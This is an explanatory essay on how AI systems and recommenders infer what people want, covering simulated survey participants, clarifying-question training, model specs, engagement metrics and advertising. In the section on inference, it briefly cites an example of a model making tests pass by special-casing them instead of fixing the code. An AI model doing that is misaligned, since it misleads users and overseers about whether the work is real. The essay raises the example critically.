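These tests all check whether a twin gives the same answer as the person it simulates. Researchers can also change something, such as by showing people a message, and check whether simulated people react as real ones do. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how easily a simulation can pass such a test without reacting at all.

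Two experiments on climate change were reconstructed with AI simulations of their participants. In the first, some of the 4,003 American participants read a message saying that 79% of their fellow citizens think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. All participants then stated their intentions to express their views publicly. In the second, 3,361 people in 11 countries read a message with a similar figure for their own country and stated whether they intended to discuss climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated each participant from the answers they had given before the message, once with the message and once without.

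Each experiment supplied two tests, one of the message's average effect on intentions and one of whether that effect depended on how badly someone had misjudged public opinion beforehand. The simulation passed a test if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its effect and the human one lay between −0.10 and 0.10 standard deviations.

Sonnet passed three of the four tests. But Shao and colleagues also considered a reference that always predicts no change, and it passed all four. Whether it passes depends only on the human data:

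|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < 0.10

In the American experiment, the average effect on intentions was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.028, so the left-hand side is 0.053. The message hardly changed people's intentions, so a prediction of no change was correct. Two other models also passed this test, even though their simulated intentions moved slightly in the wrong direction.

Simulations can do better than this reference. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, using a margin of 0.20. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, and the reference passed on 42 of those 58. GPT-4 therefore passed on 16 comparisons where the reference failed. A simulation that didn't respond to the experiments would have passed on only one or two of these. GPT-4 had evidently captured some real effects, but the total of 58 was a poor measure of how many.

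The American climate experiment also measured what people believed about other people's views. The message raised their estimates of public support by 0.351 standard deviations. In the simulation, the estimates rose by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but all five models that answered these questions showed a smaller change than people did. In Sonnet's simulation, those who had underestimated support the most also revised their beliefs the most, roughly as real people did.

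Intentions therefore stayed the same for different reasons in the two groups. Real people learned that more of their fellow citizens cared about the climate than they had thought, which suggests their intentions didn't depend much on what others believed. The simulated people barely changed their beliefs, so their results can't show whether beliefs about others affected their intentions. A campaign planner would have no grounds for trusting the simulation to predict the effect of a more persuasive message.

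A twin of Ruth could fail in the same way. Suppose she rates her intention to exercise at 6 out of 7, mainly because her colleague trains with her, while her twin answers 6 because people with her medical history usually do. A researcher could test whether the reasons match by asking both to imagine that the colleague had moved away. If Ruth drops to 3 and the twin stays at 6, the twin reproduced her intention but not her reason for it. If the twin also drops to 3, it has passed a much harder test, but it is still predicting what Ruth says she intends, which is only a modest guide to whether she exercises.

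## Tests of how assistants interpret a request

Ruth can type a request for a gym, so an assistant doesn't have to simulate her to learn that she wants one. It still has to work out what she means. "Find me a gym near my office" is an underspecified request, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading. Ruth hasn't said how near the gym must be, what she can afford, or whether she wants a suggestion or a membership.

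### Why requests differ from intentions

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines research from nine fields into a list of eleven ways communication goes wrong. Three of them explain why a request can differ from the intention behind it.

People often leave out what seems obvious to them. In one of Abbaschian's examples, a doctor handing over a patient mentions "some abdominal discomfort". The doctor is thinking of a blood count that suggests internal bleeding, and assumes the next doctor is too. But the next doctor takes the remark to mean ordinary pain after an operation.

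People also sometimes express a clear intention in words that fit a different one. At Tenerife in 1977, the crew of a departing plane radioed that they were now at takeoff, meaning that they had started down the runway. The controller thought the plane was waiting at the takeoff position. It hit another plane on the runway, and 583 people died.

People sometimes make a request before they have decided what they want. Abbaschian gives the hypothetical example of a manager who asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. When the colleague writes a risk analysis, the manager replies that this isn't what was needed, but can't say what was. The manager then asks for a call to the client, and finally for a short summary for a meeting.

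The doctor and the captain each knew something the listener didn't, and a good question at the right moment would have revealed it. The manager had not yet formed an intention on the day of the request, so nobody could have discovered it. As Abbaschian points out, no wording of the request would have been right. The rejected risk analysis may have helped more than a question would have, because it gave the manager something definite to react to.

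One request can contain both kinds of gap. On Bratman's account, intentions are partial plans, so Ruth may have a firm budget that she forgot to mention and no view about which days she'll go. An assistant can guess her budget rightly or wrongly, but it can only help her decide on the days, because she has not yet made a choice for it to guess.

Abbaschian alone classified all nine example cases, most of which are invented or stylised, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would classify misunderstandings the same way. An unformed intention is especially hard to confirm, because the only sign of it is what the speaker says and does later. Some indirect evidence suggests that unformed intentions are common in conversation. People typically reply within about 0.3 seconds, but planning even one word takes at least 0.6 seconds, so they start composing a reply before the other person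 has finished. But someone typing to an assistant is under less time pressure.

### Training a model to ask

When the missing information exists, an assistant can ask for it, but it has to choose the question. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much the answer would improve the outcome:

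value of a question = expected result of acting on the answer − expected result of acting now

Suppose someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

An assistant can't calculate this value exactly, because it doesn't know what the person cares about. M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose good questions. They took long descriptions of photographs, broke each one into at least 20 details and hid between 1 and 15 of them. A language model rewrote the remaining details as a natural request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user who knew the whole description but volunteered nothing. Finally, Qwen wrote a full description, and another model checked it for the hidden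 details with questions such as "Is the car red?" Qwen's reward was the share of hidden details that its description contained.

Qwen made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that request. An attempt gained an advantage if its questions uncovered something the others had missed. If all 32 correctly guessed that the sky was blue, the guess gave none of them an advantage.

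The baseline was the same model before training. This table gives the share of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new descriptions when simulated users answered every question.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with users who might stop answering | 18.2% | 76.4% |

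Training made little difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so most of the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. But when the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with users who might stop answering gave no clear advantage, even in tests with such users.

The researchers then tested the untrained model and the one trained with patient users on 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine. But the questions and answers were longer, so the conversations contained more words (267 compared with 195).

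The resulting pictures were also closer to the photographs. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, the conversation raised the score by 0.016 with the trained model and by 0.0085 with the untrained one. The gains are small, and M R and colleagues acknowledge that a closer match doesn't establish that the user is more satisfied. They didn't compare their method with other ways of getting a model to ask questions.

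Unlike Ruth, the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so nearly every sensible question had an answer. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to recover details that people leave out, but it has no equivalent of the Henderson account. The reward also counted all the hidden details equally. Weighting them by importance barely changed the results, but the weights came from a language model that had no information about what anyone wanted the picture for. The breakfast example, in which the best question depends on the person's purpose, remains untested.

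### Goals hidden in planning problems

People also leave things out because they are wrong about what a system will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account, leaving it overdrawn.

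To test whether language models can detect such hidden goals, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems of five kinds. In one kind, Blocksworld, a robot stacks blocks. Each problem's goal is a list of two to six conditions, such as "block 5 is on block 1" and "the robot is holding block 2". The researchers deleted at least one condition from the robot's copy of the list. They also gave an imaginary person false beliefs about the starting position and worked out the plan this person would expect the robot to follow.

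A language model then received the shortened list, the person's plan, the true starting position, and the starting position the person believed to be true. It had to name every condition in the full goal. The plan contained clues to these conditions. For example, if it included calibrating a camera for a target, the person probably wanted a picture of that target. In a second experiment, the model could first ask any number of questions, which another model, DeepSeek, answered using the full goal.

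The table shows how often two of the models named the whole goal and nothing else.

| Kind of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

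The models often came close without getting the whole goal right. In the Rovers problems, Qwen found 75% of the hidden conditions without asking anything, but a single missing or extra condition made an answer wrong. Asking questions more than tripled Gemma's score in Blocksworld but lowered Qwen's in four of the five kinds of problem. With slightly different instructions, asking helped Gemma on all five and Qwen on three. Asking can help, but these results don't support a rule that a model should always ask.

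The answers explain part of this. DeepSeek often recited the goal conditions, so the other model only had to copy them. DeepSeek also made false statements, for example that the robot's list was already complete. After asking questions, Qwen added unwanted conditions to 36% of its answers, up from 11%. Real people would make different mistakes, including mistakes about their own motives.

None of the models asked a question until the researchers told them to. That is weak evidence about ordinary use, because in the first experiment the researchers told the models to name the goal. However, M R and colleagues found that their untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

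A goal written as a list of conditions is itself a simplified representation. Two people who want the same tower of blocks for different reasons have the same list. The list also doesn't show which condition someone would give up first. Suppose Ruth's list were "near the office, under $50 a month, colleague attends". Neither gym A nor gym B satisfies all three, so an assistant couldn't use the list to choose between them. A model could get every answer right on a test that uses such lists without learning anything about what matters most to a person.

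The deletions were also random, whereas people tend to leave out what seems obvious. Obvious things are easier to guess, so models may do better with real omissions than they did with these deletions.

### What developers want from their models

Developers have published their own guidance on how models should interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. Its lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, list five things for a model to consider:

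- Immediate desires are what the user is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from.
- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. Someone who asks the model to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
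- Background desiderata are standards that the user might never think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.
- Autonomy is the user's right to decide. If the user wants to fix the bug in a way that the model disagrees with, it can say so but should still try to do it the user's way.
- Wellbeing covers the user's long-term interests. If someone says that their boss will fire them unless the code works, the model might consider whether to address the stress.

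Askell and Carlsmith want the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They mostly leave the model to judge how much it can reasonably infer.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant might respond to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files, and recommended clarifying questions where appropriate. The company revised the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

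According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also adds guidance on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. Using memories this way makes errors in a user profile more harmful.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Neither experiment on clarification tested a Claude or GPT model, so they don't show how closely those models follow the guidance. They do show that some smaller models from other developers seldom ask questions without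 prompting, and that training can make the questions much better.

### Ruth's request, read three ways

An assistant that reads Ruth's request literally will look for the closest gym and suggest gym A, across the road. It might be wrong about what she can afford. If it shows her the price, she can correct the mistake in one message by replying that $70 is too much. But this depends on her replying, and Abbaschian cites an experiment in which people were less likely to clear up misunderstandings when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words they were responding to.

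An assistant that infers a deeper goal might instead use a stored note about her blood pressure to conclude that she wants to improve her health, and recommend a swimming pool near her home. She may get something better than what she asked for if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the assistant hasn't answered her question, and anyone looking at her screen may learn about her health. She may also find the mistake hard to notice, because if the assistant has left out suitable gyms near her office, nothing in the answer shows her that they exist.

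The assistant could instead ask, "Does price or distance matter more to you?" Answering takes her a few seconds, which are wasted if neither matters much. Asking why she wants a gym could reveal more, but she might not want to explain, or might give a reason that isn't the real one.

The value of a question depends heavily on what the assistant will do next. Suppose it is 70% sure that gym A suits a user best. A wrong suggestion wastes 30 seconds of her time, while a question takes 10 seconds and reveals the right gym. If the assistant suggests gym A without asking, she loses 0.3 × 30 = 9 seconds on average, slightly less than the question would take. Suppose instead that the assistant is about to sign her up, and cancelling the wrong membership would take an hour. If it goes ahead without asking, she loses 0.3 × 3,600 = 1,080 seconds on average, or 18 minutes. Even if the assistant were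 99% sure, she would lose 36 seconds on average, so it should still ask.

When an assistant can't ask what the user meant, the best reading to act on may be a less likely one. In Abbaschian's mathematical model, a listener chooses the reading with the lowest expected loss, which depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. For example, even if an assistant thinks "clean up my desktop" probably means "delete these files", it should move them into a folder, because the user can easily delete them later but may not be able to recover deleted files.

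### Whether to go beyond the words

One objection to inferring deeper motives is that it overrides what people said. Ruth asked for a gym near her office, and an assistant that sends her to a pool near home is acting on its theory of her instead of her request. She may have considered swimming last month and decided against it. If so, the assistant is reopening a question she has settled, and people form intentions partly to avoid such reconsideration.

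The assistant's theory of what the user wants may also be wrong. Models that learn to guess people's intents for personalised answers can earn full reward without anyone checking the guesses. M R and colleagues add that an assistant with too little information falls back on its own assumptions, which can include stereotypes. They also cite an experiment in which many models became easy to nudge towards a product when the options had matching prices and ratings. Giving the models an explicit user profile suppressed the effect. Without a profile, an assistant's apparent inference about the user may partly be a response to how a web page presents its products.

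Defenders of inference reply that literal compliance can defeat a person's purpose. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who says, "edit my code so the tests don't fail". A model could make the tests pass by writing code that recognises them and produces the expected answers, but the program still wouldn't work. Paying the rent, as the bank's chatbot did, and emptying a desktop to clean it also satisfy the literal request. Choosing the literal reading is itself a guess about what someone meant, and an assistant that refused to infer anything would often be useless, because nobody can list in advance every condition that an acceptable result has to meet.

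These examples don't justify recommending a swimming pool to Ruth instead of a gym. The programmer did want the tests to pass, and the customer did want to pay the rent. The assistant had to infer an acceptable way to do these things, which is different from replacing the request with another one. An assistant that knows about Ruth's blood pressure could use it to choose among gyms near her office, perhaps favouring one with a good trainer. It could also mention the pool in a sentence at the end, which Ruth can ignore if the inference is wrong. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want a model to point out a second bug without necessarily fixing it.

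Asking her is often better still because, as M R and colleagues suggest, clarifying questions give users back choices that a system would otherwise make for them. Asking works best when she already has an answer. If her intention is as unformed as the manager's, the question can influence what she comes to want. For instance, someone asked to choose between price and distance may not think about company. A few varied suggestions that she can reject would probably serve her better, as long as the assistant doesn't treat her first reaction as final.

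Requests are hardest to interpret when the person has said two conflicting things, and published guidance may offer little help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant in January that she wants to become someone who exercises, and in March, after a bad day at work, she types "cancel my gym membership". Concern for her autonomy favours cancelling at once, while concern for her wellbeing might favour reminding her of what she said in January. If she had asked the assistant to hold her to her plan, a single reminder would respect both requests. If she had only mentioned the wish in passing, the assistant would have much less reason to delay. In either case, the assistant should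 cancel if she repeats the instruction.

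## Evidence from recommendation and advertising systems in use

An assistant can ask a user what she meant, but a video feed usually has to choose what to show her before she has asked for anything. Companies have made such choices for years using simplified records of what people click, watch and buy. Some have recently published the results of adding people's own words to these records.

### What a click records

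When Ruth taps a video called "Ten-minute workout", the company logs her account, the video, the time and perhaps how long she watched. The log doesn't record why she tapped. Her tap also depends on what the feed offered, since she can't tap a video she never saw.

Collaborative filtering is the classic way to use records of people's interactions with items. As *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) explains, it assumes that people who have interacted with similar items in the past probably have similar preferences. If 60% of the people who watched the same videos as Ruth also watched one about running shoes, compared with 5% of all users, the system will recommend that video to her. It doesn't need information about the video's content or why people liked it.

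In a common version called matrix factorisation, the system arranges interactions in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. The system gives each person a user vector and each item a matching list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers until the resulting scores roughly reproduce the filled cells, then uses them to predict the empty ones. The method has little data on new people or items.

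A recommendation system also needs a target to optimize. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes a way for people to steer their feeds with written requests, notes that modern recommenders mainly optimize for engagement, such as likes, clicks and replies. Platforms also use surveys and user controls, but these provide far fewer signals.

### When more engagement means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has impulsive preferences for whatever is tempting now, and considered preferences that reflect what she gets from the platform compared with other uses of her time.

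A simplified version shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a worthwhile clip gives Ruth 3 points of benefit, and every clip takes away 1 point because she could be doing something else. At some point in the evening, the clips stop giving her any benefit. On reflection she would then close the app, but she watches the next clip on impulse if it is tempting enough. If each further clip has probability p of being that tempting, she watches p/(1 − p) more clips on average before she stops. The table uses p = 0.5 for the first and third feeds and p = 0.95 for the second.

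| Feed | Worthwhile clips | Clips watched on impulse | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |
| More worthwhile | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |

Both changes to the ordinary feed increase viewing, but one doubles Ruth's benefit and the other leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app. A company that compared the three feeds by clips watched would pick the worst one for her. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether engagement is a good guide to users' benefit depends on what change in the content produces it.

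The company in this example has no bad motive. The problem, as in the theorem on omitted attributes, is that it pursues a score that leaves something out, in this case which side of Ruth made the choice. It could learn more by asking her the next morning whether the evening was well spent.

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a real platform in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the top posts from each of 806 Twitter users' engagement-ranked feeds and from a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

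Users judged that the author was expressing anger in 62% of the political posts that the engagement ranking selected, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. They found hostility towards the other political side in 46% and 38% respectively. Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, and they said the selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

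So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a poor guide to what they wanted from political posts. The model would predict this if political posts are unusually likely to provoke a reaction. However, the study doesn't measure impulses directly, and some users may have said they didn't want angry posts because that seemed the respectable answer. It also covers only one platform's ranking in early 2023.

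Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the collected posts by what users said they wanted. The resulting feeds contained less anger and hostility, but they may also have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to want posts from their own side. Stated preferences are closer than clicks to people's considered preferences, but people can sincerely want never to hear from those they disagree with.

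### Asking people what they will like

Milli and colleagues asked people about posts they had just read, but it would be more useful for a platform to know people's opinions beforehand. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film-rating website MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these guesses with the ratings the same members gave at least a day later.

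The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the guess to the information the recommenders already had reduced their squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question. A member may know that she disliked the trailer, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film, and neither fact is in the ratings.

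People are better at predicting their own enjoyment than the research on stated intentions might suggest, probably because the task is easier. Ruth only has to predict how much she'll enjoy a film if she watches it, not whether she will watch it. Her guess is just a number, which improves the system's prediction but doesn't give it any of her reasons.

Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only about 2% of the 26,020 guesses led to a usable later rating. People also mostly rate films they chose to watch, and someone who guessed four stars may feel inclined to give four. Chen and colleagues tested for this last effect using films that members had rated years before reporting them as unseen. The guesses couldn't have influenced those earlier ratings, but the correlation between the two was still 0.67.

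For these older films, which many people had rated, the recommenders did at least as well as the members. When the task was to put two films in the right order for one member, members got 72% of the pairs right and the trained recommenders got 64 to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a system has plenty of data and only has to rank items, asking users may not be worth the interruption.

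### Reviews compared with clicks

Many people have already explained their tastes in reviews. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues tested how useful those explanations are on six large datasets, three from Amazon and three from the book website Goodreads. They had the language model GPT-5, with no training on the task, rank the available items using the items' descriptions and a person's past reviews. They compared its rankings with those of collaborative filtering, which they tuned heavily and trained on increasing numbers of interactions.

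On the Amazon datasets, collaborative filtering needed between 0.8 and 10 million interactions to match the language model. On Goodreads it needed between 0.3 and 1 million. Combining the two kinds of record worked better than either alone. In an earlier workshop paper, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, report that text had its largest advantage when a person's history was short and remained competitive as the history grew. (This is the same Kleinberg who helped to develop the model of impulsive and considered preferences.)

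Cruz and colleagues explain the result using the economist Kelvin Lancaster's idea that goods are bundles of characteristics. Ruth's purchase of a cookbook is evidence about that one book, but if she writes that its recipes take too long on a weeknight, her comment is evidence about whether she would like any cookbook in the shop. To test this explanation, the researchers used language models to convert the reviews into a table of thousands of item characteristics and each person's stated likes and dislikes among them. The table predicted choices as well as the full text did.

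That supports Lancaster's view and partly answers one of the philosophers' objections. A record of features can be long enough to hold much of what people say about their reasons, at least the part that helps predict what they buy. The record would still be a simplification, since people can dislike slow recipes for different reasons.

The million interactions come from all the customers together, so the comparison is between one person's reviews and a whole population's clicks. A large retailer has far more than ten million clicks, so the combined result is more useful to it. GPT-5 had also already learned from an enormous amount of text, possibly including reviews of the same books and products.

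Test results also depend on how the candidate items are chosen. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) examines language models that reorder a list of candidates. Tests that guarantee the right item is on the list overstated realistic performance by 92 to 95% on three Amazon datasets. When a system had to find its own hundred candidates, it found only 2 to 19% of the relevant items, and the language model can't recommend items left out at that step. None of the strategies Wang tried significantly beat collaborative filtering on the main datasets. Wang adds that commercial systems may find more of the relevant items.

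The larger limitation is that Cruz and colleagues score both methods by what people went on to choose. If Ruth's reviews are full of praise for vegetables but she keeps buying books about cake, the method that recommends cake books scores higher. The study shows that people's words help predict their choices, but not whether a system that uses those words serves their considered preferences any better.

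### Written reasons in a live feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has used people's stated reasons in a working system. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes how the company's live-streaming service shows some viewers a short questionnaire after ten seconds of watching a stream. Viewers say whether they feel positive or negative about the stream, then explain why in their own words. They earn a small reward if an automatic judge rates the explanation highly enough.

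Between February and August 2026, Kuaishou collected 1.9 million explanations and kept the best 187,532, just under 10%. In a sample, 82% had no more than ten Chinese characters. Viewers who answered gave an average of 1.33 usable explanations each, too few to profile individual viewers, so the company grouped the explanations by streamer. It then trained a model to write likely reasons for liking or disliking a streamer and applied it to ten million streamers, most of whom no viewer had commented on.

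In one example, a performer sets off firecrackers in a farmyard. The reasons to like the stream are its humour and energy, and the reasons to dislike it are the danger, noise and pollution. If a viewer, Ruth, leaves after a minute, that alone doesn't show which of these put her off. But if she has also rejected other streams that people find noisy, the system can show her fewer noisy ones.

Kuaishou tested positive and negative reasons separately on live users. Adding positive reasons to its ranking system increased watch time by 0.99%, and adding negative reasons reduced presses of the "Hate" button by 8.16%. The second result is better evidence that viewers benefited, because pressing "Hate" is a deliberate objection, while watch time is the kind of measure that Kleinberg and colleagues warn about.

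This system stores typical reasons for liking each streamer and infers from a viewer's behaviour which of them might apply. It does not need to contain any viewer's own motive. The inferences are evidently useful for choosing the next stream, but it would be a mistake to read them as an account of why a particular viewer watches.

### Taste profiles in words

*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spotify system that uses a language model to write profiles of millions of users. Each profile covers the user's taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and when they listen. The model writes it from summaries of what the user has played, followed and hidden. Users can read their profile and add a note such as "more jazz", which the system takes into account when it next rewrites the profile.

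In a test of predicting which tracks people would play later, the text profiles scored 0.937, slightly below the 0.956 of Spotify's existing user vectors, on a measure that equals 1 when the right track always comes first. Combining the two raised the score to 0.962, 0.6% above the vectors alone, but improved predictions for only about 30% of users. The profiles did contain information specific to each person. When a language model ranked five tracks, giving it the user's own profile raised its score from 0.656 to 0.776, while giving it a stranger's lowered the score to 0.477.

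Combining the text profile with the existing vectors improved search ranking by 2.2% over using no information about the user. The vectors alone improved it by 1.7%, so the text added about half a percentage point. These gains are modest, as one would expect when the system writes the profile from much the same behaviour as the vectors. Unless the user has added a note, a sentence like "enjoys calm piano music in the evening" describes her listening, although it looks more like a motive than a list of numbers does.

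The main advantage of words is that people can use them to change the system's record of their preferences. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of suitable tracks in the top twenty from 56% to 74%. But a request for "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music, because the system converts the text into numbers that represent its topic, which is still electronic music. A user who sincerely states a preference can therefore get the opposite of what she asked for, unless the company adds a separate filter.

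Fazelnia and colleagues also list adapting to short-term change as a weakness, but their experiment gives little evidence of how serious it is. They rewrote profiles after three and seven days and found them almost unchanged. About 95% of the underlying data hadn't changed either, so a good profile should have stayed the same. Nobody has yet tested how quickly a profile adapts when someone's taste changes.

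### When the simpler record is enough

*When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of representing the same viewing history, using data on 10,000 users of a streaming service and about 240,000 films, programmes and sports broadcasts. For the simple representation, the researchers converted the description of each item a user had watched into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. For the other, a language model summarised the user's preferences in words from the same history, and the researchers converted the summary into numbers in the same way.

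Overall, the simple average of past viewing performed much better than the written summaries, whose top-ten lists contained 31% fewer of the items that people went on to watch. About 82% of users returned to at least one item already in their history, and for them an average of past viewing is naturally a good guide. The other 18% watched only new items. For this group, the summaries' top-ten lists contained 19% more of the items they went on to watch, though that could be chance. The top-hundred lists contained about 10% more, a clearer difference.

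Sabouri and colleagues suggest that a summary describes themes, which can lead to something unfamiliar, while an average stays close to the items themselves. But recommendations based on summaries covered about 80% less of the catalogue and favoured popular items, perhaps because language models are trained on more text about those. The researchers sorted users into the two groups by what they watched afterwards, which a working system can't know in advance, although people with short and varied histories were more likely to explore. The test used past data from one service. The companion paper *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) recommends the simpler methods as the default.

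An average of past behaviour is therefore enough when the future will resemble the past and a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Both are true of most evenings on a streaming service. The first isn't true for Ruth, who wants to become a person who exercises. Her history is mostly evenings on the sofa, and a written summary of them would contain no more information about her plans than an average would. She would have to tell the system her plans herself, and going by Spotify's results, asking for "more workouts" would work better than asking for "no more cooking shows".

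### The intention economy

The same records are also valuable to advertisers. In December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn argued in the *Harvard Data Science Review* that AI companies would move from selling people's attention to selling their intentions. A summary from the University of Cambridge, where both worked, describes a market in which assistants forecast and influence decisions early and sell the "developing" intentions to companies in real time. In one example, an assistant offers to book a cinema trip for a user who had earlier complained of overwork.

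Chaudhary and Penn's account of the intention economy was a forecast, and they called that economy an aspiration of the industry. The early signs they cite vary in strength. In 2023 OpenAI publicly asked for data that expresses human intention, and a Shopify director spoke of using chatbots to get at a user's intent. Apple's "App Intents" is weaker evidence, because an "intent" in that framework is an action that an app makes available, such as starting a timer, and using the word that way does not imply a plan to trade in people's purposes.

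Companies have since announced part of what the forecast describes. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements from that December. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, placed below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations, and that it would not sell users' data to them.

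These policies, which are the companies' own accounts, confirm that companies use what people say to chatbots to decide which advertisements to show. They don't describe an auction of individual intentions or an assistant that steers the conversation for a sponsor, and OpenAI explicitly ruled out the second. Search engines have long sold advertising in a similar way. Someone who types "gym near my office" will probably see advertisements for gyms. The main difference is that a conversation can reveal more about motives. While asking an assistant for advice, Ruth might mention her blood pressure, her budget and her liking for a colleague, all of which she would never type into a search box.

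### Predicting an intention and shaping one

Chaudhary and Penn's argument covers both selling predictions of what people will do and selling changes in what they do, which raise different problems. Suppose an advertisement would raise Ruth's chance of joining gym A this month from 60% to 62%, and another person's from 5% to 15%. Ruth is much more likely to join, so she is the better prospect for a gym that wants to know who will join. But a gym that wants to change someone's mind would do better to target the other person, because the advertisement raises that person's chance by ten percentage points instead of two.

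Selling the prediction can harm Ruth even if it doesn't affect what she wants. A gym that knows she has almost decided to join has no reason to offer her a discount. Selling a change in what she wants raises the question of whose purpose she is carrying out, particularly if she was undecided. In Bratman's terms, a person who is still making up her mind has no intention yet that anyone could sell, so the company would be selling its chance to help form one.

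The two are hard to separate in practice. *Straight to the Product* (Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who hadn't visited the store in the past week, visits to a product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers once an assistant had named it. On days when people looked at product pages in the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% who saw one from a similar answer given to somebody else.

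The assistants evidently had some influence on which product people looked at. The size of that influence is uncertain, because a shopper who already has a brand in mind may mention it in her question and then see it in the answer. People may also look at a product without buying it. To measure the influence properly, a researcher would have to randomize which of several suitable products the assistant named, then compare what people bought.

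The stores' own records can't show whether a customer already wanted a product or got the idea from an assistant. Ai found that 89% of the visits carried no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. If Ruth asks an assistant about running shoes, reads the name of a pair and searches for it, the store's log will look the same as if she had wanted that pair for months. A recommender that learns from such logs will treat both cases as evidence of what people like.

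A fuller record of Ruth's motives wouldn't necessarily protect her. A company can predict well enough from clicks that she will join a gym, but knowing that she worries about her blood pressure and likes her colleague would help it persuade her, since it could use either in an advertisement. Whether she benefits from the fuller record depends on who holds it and whether they are trying to help her carry out her own decision or to make the decision for her.
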